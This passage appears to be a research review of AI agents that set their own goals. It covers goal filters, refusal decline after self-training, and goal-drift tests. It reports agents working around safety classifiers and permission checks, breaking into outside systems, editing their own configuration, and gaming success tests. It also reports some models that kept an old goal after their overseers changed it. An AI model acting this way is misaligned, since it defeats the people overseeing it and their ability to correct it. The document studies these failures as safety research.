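In all these experiments, the agent chooses goals when it has no assigned task. An agent with a task may invent a *sub-goal*, an intermediate aim that serves the task but that nobody requested. One way to tell a sub-goal from a goal chosen for its own sake is to remove the task. An agent that was trying to get around a permission check to finish a user's program would then have no reason to continue, whereas an agent that had chosen breaking through permission checks as a goal in itself would keep going.

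Anthropic drew a similar distinction in its September card. Its monitoring found rare cases where Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission controls, and very rare ones where it launched other agents with permission checks turned off. Anthropic concluded that these actions were "aimed at completing the user's task rather than pursuing any independent goal". *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluation organisation METR, found that OpenAI test agents that broke into another company's systems seemed mainly to be trying to learn how they were scored.

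A sub-goal can be as harmful as a chosen goal and is harder to filter beforehand. A filter on proposed goals can reject "disable the permission check", but it will pass "finish the program" even if the agent later disables the check to finish it. LMA3 is an exception because its generator writes out the sub-goals along with the goal.

Self-chosen goals can't always be clearly distinguished from sub-goals of an assigned task. If "explore" counts as an assigned task in Szeider's experiment, then the ant algorithm was a sub-goal. Free-choice tests are also a poor guide to which sub-goals an agent will invent. Szeider's agents never requested more capabilities, but nothing they had chosen to do depended on getting them. An agent that can't finish its assigned task without another permission has a reason to request it.

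## How far the goals stayed within human bounds

No published account of these systems describes one that set itself a dangerous goal and then practised it. This is limited reassurance, because only one team counted how many unacceptable goals got through. In the table, a content filter checks what a goal is about, not whether it runs or can be learned. Leakage is the share of unacceptable goals that pass the filter.

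| System | Who supplies the goals | Who selects | Who judges success | Content filter | What the team measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMAGINE | Simulated partner and a word-swapping rule | Random draw | Learned classifier | None | Which imagined goals make sense and are achievable |
| LMA3 | ChatGPT | Random draw, later ChatGPT | ChatGPT | None | 9% of failures counted as successes; no rating of goals |
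| MAGELLAN | Experimenters | Learning progress | Experimenters' function | The list itself | Nothing to leak |
| OMNI-EPIC | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Opus, with GPT-4o rejecting dull tasks | Code by Claude 3 Opus | A request in the prompt | Success test agreed with people 72.7% of the time; no rating of goals |
| SIMA 2 | Gemini task setter | Gemini task setter | Gemini reward model | None reported | No leakage figure |
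| AutoRT | Language model, from a description of the scene | Random draw from accepted tasks | Nobody during collection | Written rules, plus human operators for some tasks | 14 of 31 unsuitable tasks passed the rules; operators refused all 14 |
| Absolute Zero | The model in training | The model in training | Python | None | No leakage figure |

IMAGINE and MAGELLAN hardly needed to measure how often their goals fell outside human bounds, because anyone could read every goal in advance. LMA3, OMNI-EPIC, SIMA 2 and Absolute Zero needed that measurement because their generators could produce goals nobody had listed. Their teams checked whether the goals were new, learnable or correctly scored, but not whether people would accept them.

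Even AutoRT's figure reflects only the researchers' own judgment, because Ahn and colleagues labelled the 259 tasks themselves and report no survey of the people who worked in the four buildings. AutoRT also never trained the model that proposed its tasks. Absolute Zero did train its proposer, but nobody examined the content of the proposals. So there is no system for which we know both how often bad goals got through and what the proposer learned from them.

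### Four ways for a goal to fall outside the bounds

Some goals are harmful in themselves. The clearest example from a system that wasn't prompted towards harm is "waste food", produced in a simulated kitchen where no food could be wasted. AutoRT proposed its most alarming tasks when prompted for them, but its ordinary proposals included milder rule-breaking, such as unplugging someone's electronics. One sample task was to move a tripod further from a person, which seems considerate but arguably breaks the rule against tasks involving humans.

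Irrelevant goals are harmless but useless, and a filter for harm would not remove them. Even when AutoRT had a command such as "collect gardening tasks", 29 of its 75 proposals had nothing to do with the command. IMAGINE's attempts to grow a lamp are another example. The waste gets worse in larger goal spaces. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, warn that a system exploring all of mathematics or all proteins might spend its effort on obscure theorems or useless molecules.

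Other goals are acceptable as written, but their success tests reward something else. In OMNI-EPIC, a robot was supposed to climb a box and jump onto a wall, but the test accepted any contact with the wall. Reviewers can't catch this by reading only the goal descriptions. The problem matters more outside a simulator. If a robot's goal is "clear the table" and the test only checks that the table is empty, the robot can earn the reward by sweeping the crockery onto the floor.

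The hardest goals to catch are acceptable alone but not when repeated many times or combined with other goals. In AutoRT's pilot study, where a supervisor rearranged the scene to raise a novelty score, the results included crooked tables and overturned recycling bins. One overturned bin is harmless, but few people would want to work in an office where this went on all day. Goals can also conflict with each other. In one scene, AutoRT proposed moving a potted plant to a sunnier spot and watering the plants. Each task is fine alone, but if the sunnier spot is next to a computer, the water could damage it. AutoRT's filter accepts or rejects each task separately and has no record of what the robots did before, so it can't detect either problem. None of the teams measured this kind of failure.

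### A filter inside a training loop

When a system retrains its goal generator, even a filter that misses 45% of unsuitable tasks acts again in every round. Whether that is enough depends on how much reward the unsuitable tasks receive. The calculation below illustrates this, but nobody has run it as an experiment.

Suppose a model proposes goals, a filter rejects some, and the agent attempts the rest and earns rewards. The developers then retrain the model so that it proposes each kind of goal in proportion to the total reward that kind earned. Let B and G be the numbers of bad and good proposals, p the share of each that passes the filter, and r the average reward for those that pass. After one round,

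$$\frac{B'}{G'}=\frac{p_B}{p_G}\cdot\frac{r_B}{r_G}\cdot\frac{B}{G}.$$

In AutoRT's ordinary test, 14 of 31 bad tasks and 200 of 228 good ones passed, so p_B/p_G is 0.45/0.88, or about 0.51. If bad and good goals earn the same reward, the ratio of bad goals to good ones roughly halves each round. Bad goals would then fall from 12% of proposals to 6.5% after one round and 0.5% after five.

Bad goals spread only if they earn more than about 1.9 times (1/0.51) the reward of good ones. At twice the reward, their share rises to 14% after five rounds. At three times the reward, it reaches 54% after five rounds and 91% after ten.

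A gap that large is plausible. Under Absolute Zero's difficulty reward, the proposer earns 2.6 times as much for a problem that the solver gets right 26% of the time as for one it gets right 75% of the time. A filter can help create the gap. When it blocks many bad goals, the agent gets little practice at them, so they stay hard while the good goals become easy. A reward for difficulty then favours any bad goals that get through. A success test that wrongly accepts failures on a bad goal would have the same effect.

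The filter with the constitution looks much stronger in the scenes that Ahn and colleagues set up with forbidden objects. The threshold is the reward ratio above which bad goals spread:

| Test | Bad tasks that passed | Good tasks that passed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 14 of 31 | 200 of 228 | 1.9 |
| Forbidden objects, unsafe proposing prompt | 2 of 36 | 13 of 13 | 18 |
| Forbidden objects, prompt without rules | 6 of 41 | 8 of 9 | 6.1 |
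| Forbidden objects, prompt with constitution | 5 of 15 | 25 of 35 | 2.1 |

The threshold of 18 is a poor guide because it comes from the prompt that asked for dangerous tasks. Adding the constitution to the proposing prompt lowers it to about its level for ordinary use. The thresholds are also uncertain because the counts are small. Across the 95% interval for the filter's true pass rate on bad tasks, the threshold ranges from 1.4 to 3.0 for ordinary use and from about 5 to 65 for the unsafe prompt.

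The model's weakest assumption is that the pass rates stay the same from round to round. Real filters tend to miss the same kinds of goals every time. In the extreme case, a filter always passes the kinds of goals it passed in the first round and always rejects the kinds it rejected, so it removes nothing after that round. The proposals then contain 14 bad goals for every 200 good ones, and any reward advantage lets the bad goals spread. AutoRT's results suggest that real filters are some way towards this extreme, since all 14 misses came from the single prompt that demanded creative tasks.

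Three other assumptions matter:

- The model assumes that the generator never invents new bad goals. If each round adds one new bad proposal for every 100 good ones, and rewards are equal, the ratio settles at about 0.01/(1 − 0.51), or 2%, instead of falling to zero.
- It assumes that rewards stay fixed. Under a learning-progress reward, a bad goal would lose its advantage once the agent had mastered it, so its share might rise and then fall. The agent would probably still have the skill.
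- It treats all bad goals alike, but the unsuitable tasks that the robot simply couldn't do would earn nothing and disappear.

### The dispute over open-ended systems

All of this concerns systems with fairly small worlds. Researchers disagree about whether bounds can hold in an *open-ended* system, one that keeps producing new things indefinitely. Hughes and colleagues, who all worked at Google DeepMind, define the term relative to an observer who watches a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, skills or goals, and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after studying the first t. The sequence is *novel* if

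$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists\, T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

so that for anyone who stops studying, something harder to predict always lies ahead. It is *learnable* if studying more of it always helps: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T. An open-ended system has both properties. A television showing random static fails the first test, because a viewer soon learns all there is to know about static. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second, because past channels say nothing about the next one.

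By this standard, the systems in the table are barely open-ended, if at all. IMAGINE's new goals fit in one printed list, and LMA3 mostly proposed recipes. Even AdA, a DeepMind agent with 25 billion possible task variants, stopped producing much novelty after about a month of training. The goals stayed within human bounds partly because the systems stopped producing new ones, so they are poor evidence about systems that keep producing them.

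Hughes and colleagues want open-ended systems, which keep producing new things indefinitely. They argue that a model trained on a fixed dataset can't do this, because an observer who has learned the dataset will eventually stop being surprised. They also argue that any superhuman intelligence would have to be open-ended, since it would need to produce knowledge that people don't already have. They mention agents that set their own goals as one way to achieve open-endedness. They also defend open-endedness on safety grounds, arguing that society will need new solutions to manage the risks of powerful AI.

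Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) start from the same definition in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* but reach a more pessimistic conclusion. If there is always a less predictable artifact to come, unpredictability is part of the design. They define the estimated risk of a future artifact as its expected harm given what the observer knows now. A safety certificate fails if today's artifacts fall below the acceptable level of risk but a later one exceeds it, so testing a system once before release isn't enough.

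This argument needs one more premise, because novelty guarantees surprises but not harmful ones. A system could produce ever stranger Python puzzles in a closed environment without hurting anybody. Sheth and colleagues concede a version of this point when they say that a failure of alignment can't be derived from novelty and learnability alone. The harm comes from the range of things the system can make and do, and that range is growing. Faldor and colleagues, for example, hope that OMNI-EPIC's successors will rewrite their own simulators.

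Sheth and colleagues support their case with incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that works in people's real accounts. In one, the agent began deleting a user's emails after its memory compression had dropped an instruction to ask first. In another, it scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed for two weeks. Both accounts are second-hand, from a news article and a web post. The email agent was pursuing an assigned task, so that incident is better evidence of lost constraints than of self-set goals. The configuration incident is more relevant to self-set goals because the agent changed its own instructions.

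*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) explains why such systems are hard to steer. It distinguishes what the designer wants (the ideal objective), what the search rewards (the explicit incentives), and what the resulting agents pursue (the agent incentives). In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive is usually a direct translation of the ideal objective, but in open-ended search it is closer to a guess about what will lead to good results. Evolution, for instance, rewarded survival and reproduction and produced intelligence along the way. The designer is like someone regulating an economy, who sets the rules but can't specify the products.

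Ecoffet and colleagues argue that it may be desirable for agents to go beyond the incentives that shaped them. They reason that people no longer simply maximise their offspring, and that much of what people value, such as justice, love and creativity, depends on that departure. Sheth and colleagues instead use evolution as a warning, citing the human taste for sugar as an example of how drives can diverge from what a process rewards.

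The human case seems to me to favour the pessimists. We approve of our departure from evolution's incentives because we are the ones who departed. An AI designer is in evolution's position, and nothing guarantees that an agent leaving its incentives behind would move towards human values. Ecoffet and colleagues partly recognise this, noting that the outcome may depend on whether there are moral truths that any capable reasoner would discover. Philosophers dispute whether such truths exist.

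Hughes and colleagues answer the worry about lost control with their definition of open-endedness, which requires that people can learn from what a system produces. If people can no longer understand its output, the system is no longer open-ended for them, so keeping people informed is part of building an open-ended system. This gives developers a good reason to care about explanation, but it doesn't make the output acceptable, because people can also understand a recipe for a poison. Hughes and colleagues treat steering as a separate and unsolved problem, since open-ended systems often have no clear objective to adjust and are unpredictable by design. Because some failures will be unforeseeable, they also want safety measures that adapt as new failures appear.

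Sheth and colleagues reply to three other objections:

- Groups of agents may learn to cooperate without outside control. They answer that coordination in a controlled setting may not last in a long, loosely constrained run, where group dynamics can also amplify failures.
- Open-ended methods can make AI safer, for example by generating varied attacks to train against. They accept this but argue that the same methods can also produce failures that are harder to predict.
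- Constraints may not work, or may slow useful research. They answer that they want early analysis of the risks, not broad limits on development.

That last answer is softer than their main position, which is that the risks need addressing "before further development". Hughes and colleagues want safety and open-endedness pursued together, because the right safeguards depend on the system's design. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest studying control in low-stakes systems before anyone builds a high-stakes one.

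Sheth and colleagues also claim that safety, speed and novelty form a trilemma, so that improving two must worsen the third. They offer no proof, and AutoRT's results only partly support the claim. Adding the constitution to both prompts produced more good tasks and fewer bad ones, so a badly designed system can improve on several counts at once. But demanding novelty did reduce safety.

### What the cases say about each kind of bound

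A closed goal list gives the most complete control over an agent's goals, provided it covers every step that uses them. In IMAGINE, by Colas and colleagues, the agent draws goals from known and imagined sentences both when it picks a goal and when it relabels old experience, so a deleted sentence must be unavailable in both steps. Until the partner has described something, the agent's goal is a string of random numbers that matches no sentence. That is harmless in Playground, but the designers of a physical robot would want to replace these random goals.

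Filters allow new goals but miss some bad ones. LEASH's checks on camera images can catch dangers that a text filter like AutoRT's would miss. Sheth and colleagues suggest a filter that would keep exploration within a set distance of behaviour known to be safe. If this were combined with OMNI-EPIC's interest check, a new task would have to be far enough from old ones to be interesting but close enough to known safe behaviour to be allowed. Fewer tasks would meet both conditions as the archive filled up.

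In the recorded cases, people refused all 14 of the bad tasks they were given, but a sample that small is consistent with their missing almost one in five. This human veto also covered only the roughly 4% of AutoRT's attempts that human operators carried out. Sheth and colleagues propose a hierarchy in which cheap monitors screen everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable or expensive reviewers. AutoRT instead assigned human checks according to which controller would do the task, so a risky task for the picking script got no individual check from a person.

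Every system in the table except AutoRT ran in a sandbox, which probably explains most of their clean record. Sandboxes are less reliable at containing capable agents. For example, the OpenAI test agents that METR investigated broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many near-term risks to arise when developers move agents from simulation to the real world, and suggest rehearsing the move by training in a rough simulator and testing in a more accurate one.

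Ecoffet and colleagues also propose a benchmark that would suit autotelic agents well. The system receives lists of wanted and unwanted outcomes, and must become good at achieving the wanted ones without ever discovering a good solution for the unwanted ones. The score would directly measure how many unwanted skills the agent learned, including those it picked up by accident.

Until such tests exist, the easiest check is to audit a random sample of the goals a system practised. If reviewers read 300 goals and object to none, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are objectionable. For LMA3's 9,000 goals, that still allows up to 90 bad ones, but reading 300 short phrases takes only about an hour. The sample should come from the goals that entered training, including relabelled ones, and for systems like OMNI-EPIC the reviewers would also have to read the success tests. Auditing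 single goals would still miss the case of the plant and the computer, so reviewers would also need to read some runs of consecutive goals.

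## Safety behaviour and goal-keeping after self-directed training

An audit of the goals an agent practised can show whether those goals were acceptable, but not how the practice changed the agent. A model could train only on harmless Python puzzles and still become more willing to write malware. Researchers have checked for this by comparing how often models refuse harmful requests before and after self-training. Other researchers have measured whether a language-model agent keeps to a goal over a long run while messages push it towards a different one.

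### Refusals before and after self-training

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested four models that had gone through Absolute Zero training, in which a model writes its own coding problems and solves them. The paper compared each model with the same model before this training, using four sets of harmful requests: HarmBench (400 requests), HEx-PHI (300), SALAD-Bench (about 21,000) and RedCode-Gen (160 requests for malicious code, given only to the coding models). The table shows the share of requests refused for RedCode-Gen, and the share of replies that an automatic judge rated safe for the others.

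| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

All 14 figures fell. Some of the smaller drops could be due to chance, since 4.5 points on HarmBench is only 18 requests, but SALAD-Bench is large enough to rule out chance there. Shao and colleagues also trained two models themselves for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps. The share of safe replies declined gradually.

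The decline is harder to interpret because none of the four starting models had gone through the usual training to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, so they had few safety habits to lose. A weak model can also get a "safe" rating by answering badly. On HEx-PHI, only replies that fully carried out the request counted as unsafe, so a reply with prohibited content that fell short of the user's aim still passed. Training that makes a model more competent could therefore lower its safety score without making it less cautious.

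This can't explain the RedCode-Gen result, because only a clear refusal with no code counted there. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B refused 50 of the 160 requests before training and one afterwards. A likely reason is that Absolute Zero never rewards a refusal. Every problem has an answer, and a reply without one earns a penalty. The same would be true of training on human-written puzzles.

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports the same test on three instruction-tuned models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, that already refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests. After 500 steps of Absolute Zero, or of another self-training method called EVOL-RL, they refused about 70% to 75%. Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps. The paper calls this an inherent risk of unconstrained self-evolution because it appeared in every model family and under both methods. The results rule out a quirk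 of one model, but they don't show whether other kinds of further training would have the same effect.

Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, which operates desktop software and so is closer to an agent acting in a world. A separate component generates exercises based on SEAgent's recent failures and makes them harder as it improves. On 140 cases from the RiOSWorld safety test, the share in which the agent completed something unsafe rose from 39.5% before training to 55.3% after it. The share rose most for phishing websites, from 18.2% to 71.4%, and fell for reCAPTCHA checks, from 44.4% to 12.5%. These two category results are weak evidence on their own because each category has only 14 cases on average.

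Greater competence probably explains part of the overall rise. The agent's success on ordinary tasks in five desktop programs went up by 18 to 28 points, and an agent that finishes more tasks will finish more unsafe ones. But the original agent had refused some harmful instructions and avoided phishing pages, and the trained one did neither. When told to insert a horrific picture into a normal video to startle viewers, the trained agent opened the editing program's file menu and started work.

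### Are self-set tasks the cause?

The model probably did not learn its bad behaviour from its own puzzles. Shao and colleagues examined the problems and solutions from an Absolute Zero run and found only coding tasks, with no explicitly harmful content. They don't report how many they checked, so their finding can't be used to estimate how often harmful content appears.

They then collected every correctly solved problem from the run and used this data for ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. The starting model was again Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

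| Training | Safe replies on HarmBench |
|---|---|
| None | 70.5% |
| Absolute Zero self-play | 63.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the same solved problems | 52.25% |

Fine-tuning did more than twice as much damage as self-play. The fine-tuned copy was never rewarded for the problems it proposed, so the decline doesn't depend on that reward. Shao and colleagues suggest that the pressure to optimise for a task is the main cause, citing earlier work by Qi and colleagues which showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can erode a model's refusals. However, both trained copies learned from problems that a model had written, so the experiment did not test training on human-written tasks.

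Refusals can also fall when people supply all the tasks and nobody changes the model's weights. Shao and colleagues had SE-Agent, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, work on 50 existing software problems for three rounds and save notes on what had succeeded. The model refused 99.4% of the RedCode-Gen requests without the notes and 54.4% with them. The prompt containing the notes also included an instruction to use them to complete the task, which may account for some of the drop. Adding a line that described the notes as "for reference only" raised refusals to 66.9%.

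In another experiment, an automatic search looked for the best way to arrange several calls to Qwen2.5-72B on a standard set of programming problems. The best arrangement it found produced three answers and picked one, and refusals on RedCode-Gen fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Most of this drop could have happened without any change in the model's own caution. If the three attempts were independent and the selection step always preferred code to a refusal, the system would refuse only when all three attempts did, which is 0.363³, or 4.8% of the time. The attempts were probably not fully independent, since the sampling settings allowed little randomness.

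So safety can decline without self-set tasks, but one result suggests that such tasks might make the decline worse. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) concludes that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves reasoning without degrading safety. In this kind of training, a program checks the answers, as in Absolute Zero, but the problems usually come from people. If both this finding and the decline after self-directed training hold, the self-written problems and the reward for proposing them may be responsible. However, these are separate studies, and differences in models, length of training or tests could also explain the gap.

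Chae and colleagues offer a more mundane possible explanation. They describe training one model in both roles as doubling the optimisation pressure, and they counted how many of a model's weights stayed exactly the same during training. Reinforcement learning on existing problems left the most weights unchanged and supervised fine-tuning the fewest. Self-play came in between, with about 45.7% unchanged in the 7-billion-parameter coding model. The safety results follow the same order, as one would expect if any large change to the weights can weaken refusals. But the comparison covers only three methods, and the publicly released models it used had been trained on different data.

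At least some of the damage is easy to repair. Shao and colleagues gave the self-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B a short course of safety training on 1,000 pairs of answers. Its share of safe replies on HarmBench rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, compared with 64.0% before self-training. The remaining gap is five requests out of 400, though they call the training insufficient to restore the model.

### Keeping an assigned goal under pressure

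A model that refuses every harmful request can still stray from its task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this *goal drift* by putting models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt sets the goal as either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each trading quarter, the agent reads an update and buys or sells shares. Every company suits only one of the two goals, so each purchase shows which goal the agent is pursuing.

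For 30 quarters, emails from stakeholders and news articles press for the other goal without ever ordering the agent to change. Appeals to being helpful, harmless or honest worked better than blunt demands. A pension trustee might write that savers will suffer unless the fund earns more, for example. The drift score compares each run with one that had no such pressure:

$$GD=\max(0,\ \phi_b-\phi_e)$$

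Here φ_b is the share of the budget that went into companies suiting the assigned goal in the calm run, and φ_e is the same share under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

When the prompt simply stated the goal, all four models drifted. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. The stronger models drifted most on profit, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both scoring above 0.9. Telling the agent that profit was its "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift, so much of it may reflect a reasonable reading of a vague instruction. A human fund manager with a one-line mandate might also respond to worried stakeholders.

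In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profits for up to 64 quarters as a means to an end, then return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet least often ended up stating the wrong goal, followed by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. This measure closely tracked the models' drift scores. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases. The other models were more likely to fail to sell their old shares than to buy the wrong new ones.

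Arike and colleagues altered the first phase to find the cause of the drift. When they replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so the models had not simply lost track of a distant instruction. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

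Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test on newer models. They scored each quarter separately, so an agent could recover. When all the money is invested, the score is the share held in the wrong companies. Under pressure alone, every newer model scored about zero for 30 quarters, and only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted.

The newer models did worse when they inherited another model's mistakes. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 quarters, then had each of the other models take over with the whole history in its context. In a separate test, they had a model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then changed its system prompt to ask for low emissions and observed it for ten more quarters.

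| Model | After taking over from a drifting agent | After its own goal changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Kept to the assigned goal | Switched |
| GPT-5-mini | Kept to the assigned goal | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | Usually found the right goal, pursued it poorly | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopted the drift | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Usually found the right goal, pursued it poorly | Mostly switched |
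| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Some drift | Kept the old goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopted the drift | Kept the old goal |

A model's resistance to contradictory instructions was a poor predictor of its resistance to drift. When a user message contradicted the system prompt, both GPT-5 models followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3 did so the next most often, yet it was among the worst at recovering from inherited drift.

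Menon and colleagues also built a hospital version, in which the agent decides the order of emergency patients in a queue. Its assigned goal is to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while patient deaths and messages urging it to go by medical need put pressure on that goal. Most models kept to the assigned goal, though many people would prefer an agent that drifted in this case. A low drift score is evidence that a model obeys its prompt, and whether that is good depends on the prompt.

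In both studies a prompt supplied the goal, so the results are only indirect evidence about autotelic agents. Arike and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not test goals a model acquires in training. An agent that ignores a stakeholder's email is following an instruction that is still in its context. These experiments can't show whether months of choosing and pursuing its own goals would change how an agent treats such an instruction, or how it would behave without one.

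### Letting go of a goal

The test in which the goal changes comes closest to measuring whether an agent will drop a goal on request. It differs from a real request because Menon and colleagues edited the original system prompt and sent no message about the change. The agent therefore had a new instruction at the top of its context and 15 quarters of its own contrary behaviour below it. Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have failed to notice the change, or noticed it and continued as before. Menon and colleagues leave both explanations open, but the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting did much better, which makes a failure to notice more plausible.

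This result also shows why drift tests alone are not enough for safety. Qwen3 resisted 30 quarters of pressure to abandon profit, which looks like reliability, but it kept pursuing profit after the people in charge had changed the goal. GPT-5.1 resisted the pressure and accepted the change. Menon and colleagues warn that agents more robust to drift may be harder to correct. Telling the two kinds of agent apart requires testing both their resistance to drift and their acceptance of correction.

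### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares a model trained on goals it set itself with a copy trained on goals people assigned. Such an experiment would start from an instruction-tuned model, because it already refuses some requests and training could weaken those refusals. One copy would go through Absolute Zero training. The other would train on the same three kinds of puzzle with the same Python checker, but with programs from a library of human-written functions.

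The two copies need puzzles of equal difficulty, because hard puzzles may change the weights more than easy ones. Absolute Zero already estimates difficulty from eight attempts at each puzzle. The experimenters could record the distribution of these estimates for the self-directed copy at every step, then pick library puzzles that the other copy solves at the same rates. They would have to repeat this throughout training, since the copies will improve at different speeds. They also need to equalise the number of updates, because the self-directed copy is also trained as a proposer. One way is to leave the proposer untrained in an extra run, as Chae and colleagues did with a smaller model. A third copy could train on the self-directed copy's puzzles without writing any, which would separate the effect of proposing from the effect of the puzzles.

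All the copies would then take the same three tests, before training and at intervals during it.

- *Refusal.* The harmful requests should cover subjects unrelated to the training. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses a sensible layout, in which household agents gain experience on harmless tasks and then face harmful instructions from a separate set. Harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones would show whether a copy had become less cautious or merely more capable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 65%, the experimenters would need roughly 1,400 requests per copy, more than three times the size of HarmBench.
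- *Drift.* The plain trading test is too easy for this purpose, because models that all score zero can't be ranked. The version with an inherited history leaves more room for differences. Small models may struggle with the trading tools, so the hospital queue, which only requires sorting, might suit them better, with a less objectionable goal.
- *Dropping a goal.* A user should tell the agent openly to stop, and the experimenters should then record whether it stops, whether it undoes what the old goal left behind, and whether it returns to that goal later.

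In the third test, each copy should also choose a goal from a menu, work on it for a while and then be asked to stop. If a prompt supplies every goal, the experiment measures obedience again, not how an agent treats goals it picked. A self-directed copy that readily gave up assigned goals but resisted giving up its own would differ from the control only in this part of the experiment, and a refusal test would miss the difference.

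The experimenters should train several copies of each kind, because two runs of the same method can have different refusal rates by chance. Training the extra copies looks manageable at this scale. Most of the work would go into building the library of human-written functions, which has to be large and varied enough to supply matching problems throughout training.

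## Does training on self-set goals give an agent a stable goal of its own?

Until someone runs a matched comparison of self-set and assigned goals, the answer depends largely on arguments. These are easy to confuse, because a "stable goal" can mean at least four things in an autotelic agent:

- *The goal within an episode.* The agent may keep working on "cube on shelf" until the episode ends, or wander off halfway.
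- *Goal-following.* The policy may pursue whatever goal arrives at its input, or it may come to favour some goals over others.
- *The mix of goals.* The share of practice that goes to each kind of goal may stay constant or shift.
- *The criterion.* The rule that picks goals, such as learning progress, interest or difficulty, may stay the same while everything it picks changes.

### A fixed criterion above changing goals

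In most of the systems described so far, the mix of goals changes throughout training and the criterion does not:

| System | What changes | What picks the goals | Does training change the picker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMAGINE | Imagined sentences join the described ones | Random draw | No |
| LMA3 | The collection grows to about 9,000 descriptions | Random draw, later ChatGPT with a set prompt | No |
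| MAGELLAN | Practice moves from grasping objects to growing carnivores | Absolute learning progress | Only its estimates of success |
| OMNI-EPIC | The archive fills with new tasks | Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o with set prompts | No |
| SIMA 2 | Tasks follow the agent's recent results | Gemini task setter | No |
| Absolute Zero | Puzzles become harder and more varied | The model in training | Yes |

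Absolute Zero is the exception because its proposer is the same network that training updates at every step, although engineers fixed the formula that rewards the proposer. Any preference it acquires for certain puzzles is stored in the same weights that produce the rest of the model's behavior. Of these designs, this one seems the most likely to produce a lasting preference about goals.

MAGELLAN's fixed criterion for choosing goals can look like a lasting goal, but no part of the system acts in order to learn more. Its sampler only outputs a goal, and its policy gets no reward for learning progress. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) describes agents in general as systems that start with a given set of goals and develop new ones while pursuing them. For example, a capuchin monkey that has learned to get food by cracking things open with a stone may go on to try cracking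 any object it finds. Unlike MAGELLAN, the monkey acts to achieve a lasting goal, getting food, even as it takes on new targets.

Some roboticists want to deliberately build a lasting goal into the robot itself. In *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) distinguish what people want from a robot (purposes), the robot's internal versions of these (desires), and the concrete goals that satisfy a desire in a particular place. For example, "fruits sorted into different containers" is a desire that applies in any kitchen, while "bananas in the basket" is a goal in one of them. Designers can hardwire a desire, such as keeping the battery charged, or the robot can learn one from a user.

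A stable desire may still not match what the user meant. In a hypothetical example, a user wants a robot to visit people during the day, and the robot gains one unit of utility per visit. It also visits at night until the user adds a penalty of ten units for doing so. Baldassarre and colleagues call the problem of matching a robot's desires to the user's purpose the purpose-desire alignment problem, and discuss several approaches without settling on one. Fixed desires also don't guarantee steady behaviour, since the robot has to choose between them. It could follow a strict ranking, or its priorities could shift with its needs and its chances of success.

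### Treating the goal as an input

The main reason to expect no lasting goal is that a goal-conditioned policy is rewarded for reaching whichever goal it is currently given. Suppose an agent draws each episode's goal evenly from 1,000 unrelated goals. A policy that always pursued the same goal would earn a reward in about one episode in a thousand, while a policy that pursued the goal it was given could earn one every time. Training therefore works strongly against any preference that competes with the current goal.

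Relabelling also pushes the network to rely on the goal it is given. In the cube example, opening the gripper over the tray earns a reward of 1 under the goal "cube in tray" and 0 under "cube on shelf". The state and action are the same in both cases, so the network can only learn when to open the gripper by using the goal.

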